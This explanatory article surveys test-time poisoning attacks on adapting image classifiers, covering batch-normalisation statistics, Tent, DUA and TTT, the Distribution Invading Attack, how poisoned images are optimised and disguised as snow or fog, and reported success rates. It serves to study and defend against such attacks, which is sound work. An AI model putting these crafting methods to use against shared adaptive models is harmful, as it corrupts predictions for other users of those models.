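# Poisoning attacks on test-time adaptation in image classifiers, and what carries over to language models with surprise-driven memory

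## What does an image classifier change when it adapts at test time?

An image classifier is a trained network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Engineers usually freeze its parameters after training, so every user gets the same network. With test-time adaptation (TTA), the classifier keeps adjusting some of its internal numbers during use, based on the images it receives but without being given their correct labels. This often keeps it accurate on images unlike those it trained on. However, one person's image can also change the answer another person receives, and researchers have published attacks that exploit this since 2023.

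Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it sees later. Fog, a worn sensor or a new hospital scanner can each cause it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure how much such shifts hurt performance. The benchmark uses the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, and applies 15 algorithmic corruptions, including snow, defocus blur and JPEG compression, at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same treatment to the 10,000 small test images in each of CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. Classifiers tested on these benchmarks should have been trained only on clean images. The corruptions aren't chosen to fool a particular network, so the benchmarks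 measure average performance under ordinary damage rather than worst-case performance under attack.

Adaptation can greatly reduce errors. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested a 26-layer network on CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption severity. The network mislabelled 40.8% of the images without adaptation and 14.3% with it. It adapted to the test images before classifying them, which is easier than classifying each image as it arrives in a live stream.

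### The normalisation layer

Most of these methods work on one kind of layer. Inside a convolutional network, each layer turns an image into a stack of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers (activations) that record how strongly some learned visual feature appears at each position. A batch-normalisation (BN) layer rescales every channel before passing it on. For image $b$ in the batch, channel $c$ and position $(h,w)$, it computes

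$$z'_{bchw}=\gamma_c\,\frac{z_{bchw}-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_c$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the BN statistics. The scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$ are the affine parameters, which the network learned by gradient during training.

In ordinary use all four numbers stay fixed, and the statistics are running averages from the training data. Because the statistics are fixed, the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in its batch, a side benefit that Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*.

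Their own method gives that up. It recomputes the statistics from whatever batch has just arrived:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w}z_{bchw},\qquad \sigma_c^2=\frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w}(z_{bchw}-\mu_c)^2$$

Here $B$ is the number of images and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the channel. If fog raises a channel's activations across the whole batch, subtracting the new mean brings them back into the range that the next layer received in training. Nado and colleagues used batches of 500 images on CIFAR-10-C and 100 on ImageNet-C, and found that the method worked less well on more natural kinds of shift than on synthetic corruption. Papers on attacks call the method TeBN. It needs no gradient and carries nothing over between batches, since the statistics are computed afresh for each one. But because the sum runs over $b$, every image in the batch affects how every other image is normalised.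 The first published attack on TTA used this statistics route.

A batch is not always at hand. A car's camera delivers one frame at a time, and for such cases Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, proposed dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA), which starts from the training statistics and nudges them with each new image. DUA makes a small batch out of flipped, cropped and rotated copies of the image, measures their mean $\mu_k$, and updates

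$$\hat\mu_k=(1-w_k)\,\hat\mu_{k-1}+w_k\,\mu_k,\qquad w_k=\rho_k+\zeta,\qquad \rho_k=\omega\,\rho_{k-1}$$

with $\rho_0=0.1$, a decay factor $\omega$ below 1, and a floor $\zeta$ under the step size. The variance follows the same rule. Early images therefore move the statistics most, and later ones fine-tune them.

DUA changes no weights, but its changes to the statistics carry over from one image to the next. Each later update shrinks an earlier image's influence by a factor of $1-w_k$, so the influence fades but never ends at a definite point. Mirza and colleagues needed fewer than 1% of the unlabelled test images to cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 49.2% to 26.8%. Needing so few images is useful in a car, but it also means that a handful of images can move the statistics a long way.

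### Learning from its own predictions

Tent, the method behind the 14.3% above, recomputes the BN statistics for each batch as TeBN does and then also trains the affine parameters. With no labels to train on, it uses the entropy of the prediction,

$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c)$$

which is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one label. For two labels, an even split gives 0.69 and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. A batch arrives, the network normalises it with the batch's own statistics and returns its predictions, and then one gradient step changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ so as to lower the average entropy. As Wang and colleagues note, this step comes after the predictions, so it affects only the next batch. The affine parameters make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, but they sit in every normalisation layer, and every later user meets the new values.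 This is the weight route. Tent therefore has both: a poisoned image can disturb its own batch through the statistics and later batches through the weights.

Minimizing entropy makes sense because confident predictions are, on the whole, more often right. But the formula doesn't use the correct label, so the classifier can lower its entropy just as well by becoming confident in a wrong one. This happens even without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

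Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL), which Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) introduced in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, is a close relative. It takes the most probable label as if it were correct (a pseudo-label) and trains the affine parameters towards it. The loss is

$$\ell=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the pseudo-label. As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$. For larger $q$ its slope is smaller than that of cross-entropy by a factor of $p^q$, so an unsure guess, which is more likely to be wrong, moves the parameters less. A confident wrong guess still moves them almost as much as before.

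Test-time training (TTT) predates these methods and learns from a self-supervised task instead. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a network with a shared trunk and two branches. One branch predicts the real labels, and the other predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which needs no human labels. When a test image arrives, the network trains on the rotation task using copies of that image, which changes the trunk, and then classifies the image. The standard version takes ten gradient steps and discards the changes after each image, so they never affect other users. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes. It improved accuracy further in their tests, but it is the version an attacker can poison. Sun and colleagues used group normalisation,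 which computes statistics within each image, so images do not share normalisation statistics.

### Why later methods hold back

Keeping every change is risky even without an attacker. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C one after another without a reset. Tent's error was 37.2% on the first corruption, against 73.0% for the frozen network, but by the fifteenth it was 90.4%, against 41.2%. Its average error over the sequence was 60.9%, worse than the frozen network's 46.4%. Recomputing only the BN statistics gave an average error of 35.4%. Since Tent recomputes them too, the harm must come from the accumulated changes to the affine parameters.

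The end point of such a slide is collapse, which Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, define as the state in which the probability of predicting some class falls to zero although images of that class keep arriving. They regard a full reset as the only remedy. Four methods that later attacks target try to prevent it:

- EATA, from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, learns only from images with low-entropy predictions that differ from its recent average prediction, and penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original task.
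- SAR, from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, also skips high-entropy images, steers towards parameter values around which small changes barely alter the entropy, and resets itself when its average entropy falls suspiciously low.
- CoTTA, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed as their remedy, trains all the weights towards the predictions of a slowly moving average of the model, and at each step returns a random 1% of the weights to their original values.
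- ROID, from Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, gives more weight to certain and varied predictions, averages the adapted parameters with the original ones after every step, and corrects its output for changes in how common each label is.

The SAR paper attributes much of the instability to BN itself, whose statistics become unreliable when batches are small, mix several kinds of shift or contain too many images of one class. SAR is therefore designed for networks with group or layer normalisation, which do not pool statistics across the batch. *Adapt in the Wild*, a 2025 extension, also constrains the network's internal features.

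Adaptation can still fail over long streams. Marsden and colleagues compared the leading methods on ImageNet-C. All of them lowered the error over 5,000 images per corruption, but at 50,000 all but a few collapsed or began to get worse. CoTTA held up in its designers' tests, but when *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) ran it through CIFAR-10-C 100 times in a row, its accuracy eventually fell below that of the method it was compared with. An attack on a lasting method therefore has to be judged against how much that method would have decayed without the attack over a stream of the same length.

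The table lists what each method changes and which inputs the change affects. If a method that updates weights also recomputes BN statistics, as Tent and EATA do, inputs in the same batch also affect each other's predictions through those statistics, as in TeBN.

| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | Who else meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeBN | BN statistics | One batch | The rest of the batch |
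| DUA | Running BN statistics | Fades over later images | Later inputs |
| Tent | BN statistics and affine parameters | Statistics one batch, parameters until reset | The rest of the batch and later batches |
| RPL | Affine parameters | Until reset | Later batches |
| TTT, standard | Shared trunk | One image | Nobody |
| TTT, online | Shared trunk | Until reset | Later inputs |
| EATA | BN statistics and affine parameters, the latter anchored | Statistics one batch, parameters until reset | The rest of the batch and later batches |
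| SAR | Affine parameters | Until reset, which can be automatic | Later inputs |
| CoTTA | All weights | Random restoration wears it away | Later inputs |
| ROID | Normalisation parameters | Averaging wears it away | Later inputs |

An operator can also restore the original weights after every batch, with any adaptation method. Images in one batch then can't affect later batches through the weights, but according to the SAR paper, the classifier also loses whatever it could have learned from earlier images.

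### What the attacker does, wants and knows

The familiar way to fool a classifier is the adversarial example: the attacker takes an image $x$ with true label $y$ and looks for a barely visible change that makes a fixed model get it wrong. In symbols, the attacker picks $x'$ close to $x$ so as to maximise the loss $L(f_\theta(x'),y)$. Only the attacker's own image gets a wrong label, and $\theta$ never moves. Poisoning an adapting model reverses this. The attacker submits a set of poisoned samples $A$, other people submit benign samples $B$, and the attacker tries to maximise

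$$\sum_{(x,y)\in B}L\big(f_{\theta(A\cup B)}(x),\,y\big)$$

Adaptation changes $\theta$, which here includes the statistics as well as the weights, and leaves the benign images as their owners sent them. Many attacks on fixed models send slight variations of one image and watch how the answers change. As *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out, an adapting model changes with each query, so the attacker is comparing answers from different models.

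Test-time poisoning is closer to poisoning of training data, because in both cases the attacker works through the model's own learning. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* that the test-time version is harder. A training set passes through the model many times and shapes all its weights, whereas an adapting model usually sees each image once, updates only a small part of itself, and keeps receiving benign images that may counteract the poisoning. However, the test-time attacker only has to send images and needs no access to the training process.

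Attacks on test-time adaptation can have different goals. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) defines a targeted attack as one that aims to make the classifier give one chosen benign image a chosen wrong label. A stealthy targeted attack also tries to leave the other predictions intact so that nobody notices. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error on all benign images. Hoang and colleagues add the goal of collapse, where the classifier stops predicting at least one class. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) adds the most recent goal, a kind of backdoor that used to require access to training. The adapted model misclassifies only images that carry a particular trigger pattern.

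The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much. A white-box attacker can read the model's current weights. Park and colleagues mostly assume one who also knows the adaptation method, the other images in the batch and even their labels, which they present as a worst case. A grey-box attacker knows only the architecture and initial weights, and uses them to build a surrogate model for crafting the poison. This is realistic when a service starts from a public model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers to queries. The papers use these terms inconsistently. The attacker in Cong and colleagues' paper sees neither weights nor outputs and knows only what the training data looked like, but Su and colleagues call that attack grey-box and Hoang and colleagues call it white-box.

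The results also depend heavily on whether the attacker is assumed to be able to see other users' images while crafting the poison, which an ordinary cloud service would not allow. The assumed timing matters too, since an attacker who sends all the poison before any benign image arrives has an easier task than one who must mix it into live traffic. Studies measure success differently. Su and colleagues define the attack success rate as the error rate on benign images, which includes mistakes the classifier would have made without an attack.

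### Is anyone running such a system?

Researchers have proposed many uses for test-time adaptation. Rusak and colleagues were thinking of self-driving cars, quality control in factories and hospital scanners, and Mirza and colleagues tested DUA on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes. Recent work tends to target small personal devices. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, ran their method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026) proposes adaptation for smart glasses. The Raspberry Pi method keeps all weights frozen and searches for a separate correction for each image, so an attacker has no shared batch or lasting weight change to exploit.

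There is much less evidence that TTA is used in practice. Cong and colleagues write that it is already used in security-sensitive settings such as autonomous driving, but for driving they cite the DUA paper, a benchmark study. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) described the common practice at the time as training on broader data in the hope of avoiding the shift altogether. A year later, the SAR paper called instability a key obstacle to deployment. Speed is another obstacle. *Tempora* (2026) observes that evaluations typically hold back each batch until the model has finished adapting to the previous one, whereas live traffic keeps arriving while the model adapts. It mentions phone cameras and tumour segmentation as applications where vision models already work under changing conditions, but does not report that those models adapt.

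An attacker can poison other people's predictions only if they all share a model. Nado and colleagues at Google describe large systems that routinely group hundreds or thousands of incoming examples into a batch because the hardware runs more efficiently that way. But a public service that lets those batches change a shared model appears in these papers only as an assumption. Su and colleagues place their attack in a cloud service of this kind but don't name a real one. Such a service may exist without anyone having written about it.

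## How can one person's image change the prediction on another's?

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the BN layer, which let the images in a batch affect one another only during training. TeBN and every method that builds on it also let them affect one another when the classifier is in use. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) used this influence for the first attack on test-time adaptation, called the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). The attacker adds a few crafted images to a batch, which causes the classifier to mislabel someone else's untouched image in the same batch.

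### One channel, worked through

Take one channel of a BN layer and a batch of 200 images, and suppose for now that each image contributes a single activation. The 190 benign activations have mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker's ten images all produce an activation of 10. The batch statistics are then

$$\mu=\frac{190\cdot 0+10\cdot 10}{200}=0.5,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{190\cdot 1+10\cdot 10^2}{200}-0.5^2=5.70$$

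and the standard deviation is about 2.39. With a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, a benign activation of 1.0 would have stayed at about 1.0 in a clean batch. It now becomes $(1.0-0.5)/2.39\approx 0.21$, so the next layer receives about a fifth of the signal it should. A benign activation of 0 becomes −0.21. In many networks the next step replaces negative values by zero, so benign activations between 0 and 0.5, which would have passed in a clean batch, now disappear.

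The same arithmetic works for any share $r$ of poisoned images at any height $a$. A benign activation $x$ becomes

$$\frac{x-ra}{\sqrt{(1-r)(1+ra^2)}}$$

Park and colleagues proved that a single value can move a mean by any amount if that value is unbounded. But the standard deviation grows along with the mean, so the normalised activation approaches a limit as $a$ grows. That limit is $-\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$, or −0.23 for a 5% poison share, whatever the value of $x$. Extreme poison therefore erases the differences between benign images in that channel. Poison at −10 instead of 10 would turn a benign 0 into +0.21, so the attacker can push a channel up as well as down. The attacker can steer an image towards a particular wrong label by pushing each of the network's many channels in a suitable direction.

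The statistics of a real convolutional layer are harder to shift than those in the worked example. The layer pools them over all positions in the image as well as over the batch, as Ioffe and Szegedy specified. If the channel is an 8-by-8 grid, 200 images supply 12,800 activations. Suppose each of the ten poisoned images reaches 10 at one position and looks ordinary everywhere else. The mean then shifts by only 0.008, and the standard deviation rises to 1.04. To match the worked example, the attacker has to raise the activation across the whole image. Pixel values also have a fixed range, which limits how large an activation any image can produce.

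But the disturbance can build up with depth. Benign images leave the first BN layer slightly changed, the second layer computes its statistics from those changed activations, and so on to the output. Wu and colleagues compared the statistics with and without an attack in all 53 BN layers of an ImageNet network. The difference stayed small in most layers and jumped in the last few, most of all in the 52nd. An attack can therefore succeed without producing unusual statistics in the early layers.

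### How the attacker finds the images

An attacker who knows the weights can calculate which change to a poisoned image would move the target most. Write $t$ for the target's activation in one channel, $x_i$ for that of one poisoned image and $n$ for the batch size, with a hat for values after normalisation. Then

$$\frac{\partial \hat t}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{1}{n\sigma}\left(1+\hat t\,\hat x_i\right)$$

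The 1 in the brackets comes from the change in the mean, and the product comes from the change in the standard deviation. The derivation by Wu and colleagues has a minus sign where the algebra gives a plus. With the values from the worked example, raising one poisoned activation from 10 to 11 lowers the target's normalised activation by about 0.004. Because of the factor $1/n$, a single image in a large batch has little effect, so the attacker usually needs several that shift the target's activation in the same direction.

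The full problem has two levels, because the classifier adapts to whatever the attacker submits. Let $A$ be the poisoned and $B$ the benign images, $s$ the BN statistics, $\phi$ the affine parameters, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\ell$ the adaptation method's own loss, such as entropy. The attacker solves

$$\min_{A}\;L_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{s,\phi'}\big)$$

subject to

$$s=\big(\mu(A\cup B),\,\sigma^2(A\cup B)\big),\qquad \phi'=\phi-\eta\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(A\cup B;\,s,\phi)$$

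The first line represents the attacker's choice of images, and the second represents the classifier's response. Wu and colleagues have the classifier take its gradient step before it predicts, so the poisoned images could affect predictions on their own batch through the updated weights as well as through the batch statistics. Tent, as first published, predicts before it takes the step.

What the attacker minimises depends on the goal. For a targeted attack on image $x_t$ with a chosen wrong label $\tilde y$, the loss is

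$$L\big(f(x_t),\tilde y\big)$$

where $L$ is cross-entropy. For an indiscriminate attack it is the benign images' total loss with the sign reversed. A stealthy targeted attack adds a term to the targeted loss that keeps the remaining benign images correct:

$$L\big(f(x_t),\tilde y\big)+\omega\sum_{(x,y)\in B\setminus x_t}L\big(f(x),y\big)$$

The weight $\omega$ sets how much success the attacker gives up in order to go unnoticed.

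The search is projected gradient descent, a standard way of making adversarial examples. In each round the attacker puts the current poisoned images into the batch, recomputes the statistics layer by layer, runs the relevant benign images through the network and calculates the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel of every poisoned image by 1/255 of its range in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips any value that has left the valid range. Wu and colleagues ran 500 rounds, enough for a pixel to cross its full range almost twice. Without further limits, the poisoned images need not look like photographs, and a search that starts from random noise ends with something close to noise. In an illustration on Wu and colleagues' conference slides, the target is a picture of a fish, which the classifier labels correctly until the poisoned statistics make it predict a cat.

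### The shortcut, and which route it measures

Simulating the classifier's gradient step in every round of the attacker's search takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues ignored the step in most of their experiments and set $\phi'=\phi$. They argue that adaptation methods usually take one small step per batch, so the affine parameters hardly change before the classifier makes its predictions. The statistics need no such approximation, because computing them takes no gradient step. Ignoring the step also means the attacker doesn't have to know which adaptation method the classifier uses.

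The full two-level search took about ten times as long as the shortcut and usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. Sometimes it did worse. With 40 poisoned images on CIFAR-10-C, for example, the full search succeeded against Tent in 82.8% of trials and the shortcut in 83.9%. Park and colleagues later used the same shortcut.

The main DIA results therefore measure the statistics route. The attacker crafts the poison as if the weights were fixed and does not plan for any weight update. The results fit this reading. In the main targeted trials, TeBN, which updates no weights, was at least as easy to attack as the methods that do. When Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, the success rate of five poisoned images on ImageNet-C fell from 75.7% to 52.0% against Tent. Taking five gradient steps per batch instead of one brought it down to 58.1%.

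Those falls are weak evidence that larger updates protect against the attack. The higher learning rate lowered accuracy on benign images by about four points, and with 20 poisoned images the attack still succeeded in at least 98% of trials under either change. An attacker who included the weight update in the search might also recover some of the loss, but the comparison with the full search covers only the usual learning rate and a single step. The figures may also include a small effect from the weights, since every method except TeBN carried its updated weights from one poisoned batch to the next. The shortcut is no use to an attacker when the network has no BN layers, so Wu and colleagues had to try another attack there.

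### How often it works

Wu and colleagues ran their tests on all 15 corruptions at the middle severity, using a 26-layer network on the two CIFAR benchmarks and a 50-layer network on ImageNet-C. Each trial was one batch of 200 images, including the poison. For each trial, they picked one benign image and one wrong label at random, and counted a success only if the classifier gave the image that label. They ran 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C.

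Wu and colleagues attacked six adaptation methods that all recompute the BN statistics for each batch: TeBN, Tent, RPL and three other ways of learning from pseudo-labels. Hard pseudo-labelling trains towards the most probable label with ordinary cross-entropy, soft pseudo-labelling trains towards the whole set of predicted probabilities, and conjugate pseudo-labelling derives its labels from the loss function that the network was originally trained with. The table gives the success rates they report for targeted attacks with unrestricted pixels.

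| Benchmark | Poisoned images in 200 | TeBN | The five methods that also update weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2–25.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7–49.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 82.9–86.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.1–32.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 71.6–87.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 57.9–75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 92.8–98.7% |
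| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Chance can explain hardly any of these successes. Without an attack, TeBN mislabels 10.7% of CIFAR-10-C images, and those mistakes are spread over nine wrong labels, so a wrong label picked at random in advance would match its prediction in about 1% of trials.

Ten poisoned images almost always succeed on ImageNet-C but fail about three times in four on CIFAR-10-C. One likely reason is that the ImageNet-C classifier is much less confident even without an attack, when it gets 47.8% of images wrong under TeBN. The results by corruption fit this explanation. Five poisoned images succeeded in every trial on defocus blur but in only 48% on changed brightness, the corruption that classifiers handle best. Success also rose with the severity of the corruption. Image size may also matter, since an ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image, which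 gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

The share of poisoned images in a batch matters more than their number, as the formula for one channel suggests. Wu and colleagues kept the share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200. On ImageNet-C, the success rate against TeBN was practically 100% at every batch size, even with one poisoned image and nine benign ones. On CIFAR-10-C, it stayed between 55% and 61%. Small batches weakened the attack only on CIFAR-100-C, where it succeeded in 75% of trials at a batch size of 10, compared with 94% at 200. Processing images in small batches therefore gives an operator little extra protection, and it lets an attacker target a particular batch with fewer poisoned images.

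Indiscriminate attacks also pushed error rates much higher. Twenty poisoned images raised TeBN's error on the benign ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%, and Tent's from 45.5% to 75.0%. Forty poisoned images raised TeBN's error from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C.

The error without any adaptation is a fairer baseline than the unattacked error. The same ImageNet network with its training statistics left in place mislabels about 60.2% of these images. TeBN's error is slightly lower than that with five poisoned images in 200, at 57.4%, but with ten it rises to 67.2%, which is worse than not adapting. Keeping the training statistics and updating only the affine parameters doesn't solve the problem, because Wu and colleagues found that the methods then lost most of their benefit.

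### Does the kind of network matter?

Wu and colleagues first supposed that a network with more BN layers would be easier to attack, since poisoned statistics can enter at each one. On CIFAR-10-C they compared the 26-layer ResNet from the main tests, which has 28 BN layers, with a wide ResNet that has 25 and a VGG-19 that has 16. With 40 poisoned images against TeBN, the success rates were 92.8%, 93.7% and 79.1%, much as they expected. With ten poisoned images, the ranking reversed, and the rates in the same order were 25.9%, 16.3% and 41.7%. They therefore restricted the claim to attacks with enough poisoned images. Even that claim is tentative, because the three networks also differ in width and wiring.

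Training networks to handle corrupted images helped a little. AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training images in varied ways to prepare a network for shift. On two ImageNet networks trained with them, attacks on TeBN using five poisoned images succeeded 72.5% and 67.2% of the time, down from 80.8%. With ten poisoned images, the success rate was above 95% on both networks.

Choosing more carefully which images to learn from did not stop the attack either. Wu and colleagues tested the attack on ETA, which selects images as EATA does but lacks its penalty on parameter changes. On ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded in 81.6% of trials with 10 poisoned images and 99.5% with 20. This is expected because the attack works through the batch statistics, and every image in the batch has already contributed to those by the time ETA selects images for the gradient step.

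### Hiding the poison, and hiding the damage

An operator might notice something wrong with the unrestricted poisoned images, so Wu and colleagues also tested poison that starts from an ordinary corrupted photograph and changes each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. With five poisoned images on ImageNet-C, a limit of 32/255 of the pixel range made little difference to the success rate. At 8/255, where a person can barely see the change, the attack could still come close to 100% success, but it needed 32 poisoned images, compared with 16 when the pixels were unrestricted.

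The attacker can also disguise malicious images with artificial weather. If the benign images all show snow, the attacker can add artificial snow to clean photographs, using the same kind of gradient search to choose the strength and direction of the flakes. For fog, the search adjusts the random pattern that generates it. Twenty such images in a batch of 200 succeeded in 60–68% of trials with snow and 72–84% with fog, depending on the adaptation method, whereas 20 unrestricted images succeeded every time. These figures are rough because there were only 25 batches for each corruption, so one success changes the rate by four percentage points.

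An attacker who needs 40 images to change one prediction on CIFAR-10-C will probably cause errors on other images too, and an operator who monitors accuracy could notice the sudden drop. With $\omega=0.1$, the stealthy version of the attack lowered accuracy on the other benign images by only about two points and still succeeded against TeBN in more than 75% of trials. Its success rate fell more on the wide ResNet than on the other two networks.

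### What the attacker has to know

DIA requires a great deal of access. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker can read the classifier's current weights and every benign image in the batch, and they suggest that a malicious insider could do so. The indiscriminate version also uses the true labels of all the benign images, which even the operator would not normally have. The stealthy version uses true labels for the images the attacker tries to protect. An attacker could perhaps substitute the classifier's own predictions, but on ImageNet-C nearly half of those are wrong.

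How hard the weights are to get depends on the adaptation method. With TeBN, anyone who knows which public model a service runs can download its weights. With Tent, a white-box attacker needs a fresh copy of the weights for every batch.

The benign images are a bigger obstacle. The attacker has to see them before the classifier does, run hundreds of rounds of optimisation against them, and get the poisoned images into the same batch. Someone inside an organisation that collects images during the day and classifies them at night might manage this. In their preprint, Wu and colleagues conceded that knowledge of the benign images may be hard to obtain, since some users keep their uploads secret. The published version adds a small test in which the attacker lacks this knowledge. Su and colleagues argued that overly strong assumptions may have led researchers to overstate the risk. A later paper,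 *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, includes access to other users' data among the criteria it uses to compare attacks.

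## What happens when the poison enters the weights?

An attacker using DIA has to get poisoned images into the same batch as the target. Poison that changes the weights can arrive hours earlier, in a batch of only the attacker's images. It then affects every later user until the operator resets the model or benign images undo the change, and the attacker doesn't need to see those users' images.

The poison has to do its work through a gradient step. Write $\phi$ for the weights that adaptation changes, $\eta$ for the learning rate, $\ell$ for the adaptation loss and $a$ for a poisoned image. The classifier moves its weights to $\phi'=\phi-\eta\nabla\ell(a)$. For a later benign image $x$ with true label $y$, the classification loss changes by approximately

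$$L(x,y;\phi')-L(x,y;\phi)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla L(x,y),\,\nabla\ell(a)\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Adaptation lowers the loss when the product is positive and raises it when the product is negative. The attacker therefore wants a poisoned image whose gradient is large and points against the gradients of benign images.

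### Does an uncertain prediction cause the largest update?

A common explanation of attacks on Tent is that images with high-entropy predictions cause the largest updates. Cong and colleagues, for example, craft images to have high entropy and attribute the attack's success to their high loss.

The gradient of the entropy doesn't support this. A classifier produces a score $z_k$ (a logit) for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of $p_c$ with respect to $z_k$ is $p_c(\delta_{ck}-p_k)$, where $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 if $c=k$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

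$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-\sum_c(\log p_c+1)\,p_c(\delta_{ck}-p_k)=-p_k(\log p_k+H)$$

If the prediction is uniform over $C$ labels, then $\log p_k=-\log C$ and $H=\log C$, so the gradient is zero for every logit and, by the chain rule, for every weight. The most uncertain prediction possible therefore causes no update. Entropy is at its maximum there, and the slope at a maximum is zero.

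For two labels, the size of the gradient simplifies to $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the more likely label.

| Probability of the more likely label | Entropy | Size of the gradient for each logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With two labels, the entropy gradient peaks when the more likely label has a probability of about 0.82. With ten labels, if the nine less likely ones share the remaining probability equally, the gradient for the top label's logit peaks when that label's probability is about 0.67. The entropy there is 1.36, well below the maximum of 2.30. Moderately uncertain predictions therefore produce the largest gradients on the logits. How far the weights move also depends on how strongly each logit responds to them, which varies from image to image.

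An attacker who fully maximised entropy would thus produce images that have no effect on Tent. Attackers who craft the poison on a surrogate model, and can change each pixel only slightly, probably fall short of a uniform prediction on the real target, so their images may produce a strong gradient. Entropy minimisation also pushes an unsure prediction towards whichever label is slightly ahead, which is often the wrong one for a damaged image.

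An image that leaves Tent's weights unchanged can still change them under other adaptation losses, such as RPL. RPL treats the most likely label as correct, and the slope of its loss for that label's logit is $p^q(1-p)$ in size, where $p$ is the label's predicted probability. With ten labels and $q=0.8$, the value Cong and colleagues used, a uniform prediction gives a slope of 0.14, about half of the maximum of 0.29.

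For TTT, a high loss does mean a large gradient. The classifier rotates the image itself, so it has a definite label for each copy. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct rotation's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that rotation, so it grows as the network becomes more wrong. Cong and colleagues found that the rotation loss was close to 0 for benign images and around 1.5 for poisoned ones. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the correct rotation and a slope of 0.78. They also attribute RPL's resistance to the narrower range of its losses, but a large loss can have a small gradient, as Tent's does near a uniform prediction.

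Park and colleagues plotted entropy and gradient size together for benign and poisoned images. They used CIFAR-10-C images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, in batches of 200 that included 40 poisoned ones. The poisoned images clustered at low entropy and small gradients in both targeted and indiscriminate attacks. This agrees with the formula for confident predictions but provides little evidence about uncertain ones, because Park and colleagues crafted the poison as if the weights were fixed, so nothing in their search favoured images with large gradients.

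Their measurement exposes a weakness in filters that skip uncertain images. ETA skips images with high entropy, and SoTTA, another adaptation method, skips those with low confidence. After filtering, poisoned images still made up at least 15% of what remained, compared with 20% of the original batch. Such filters might do better against the high-entropy poison that Cong and colleagues used, a point Su and colleagues make about simple confidence thresholds.

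### Forgetting by rotation

*Lethean Attack* (Perry, 2020) showed three years before DIA that an attacker could ruin a classifier through its weights. The attack targets online TTT, the version that keeps its changes after each image. It is named after Lethe, the river in Greek myth whose water makes people forget. Cong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each present their work as the first of its kind, and neither group cites Perry.

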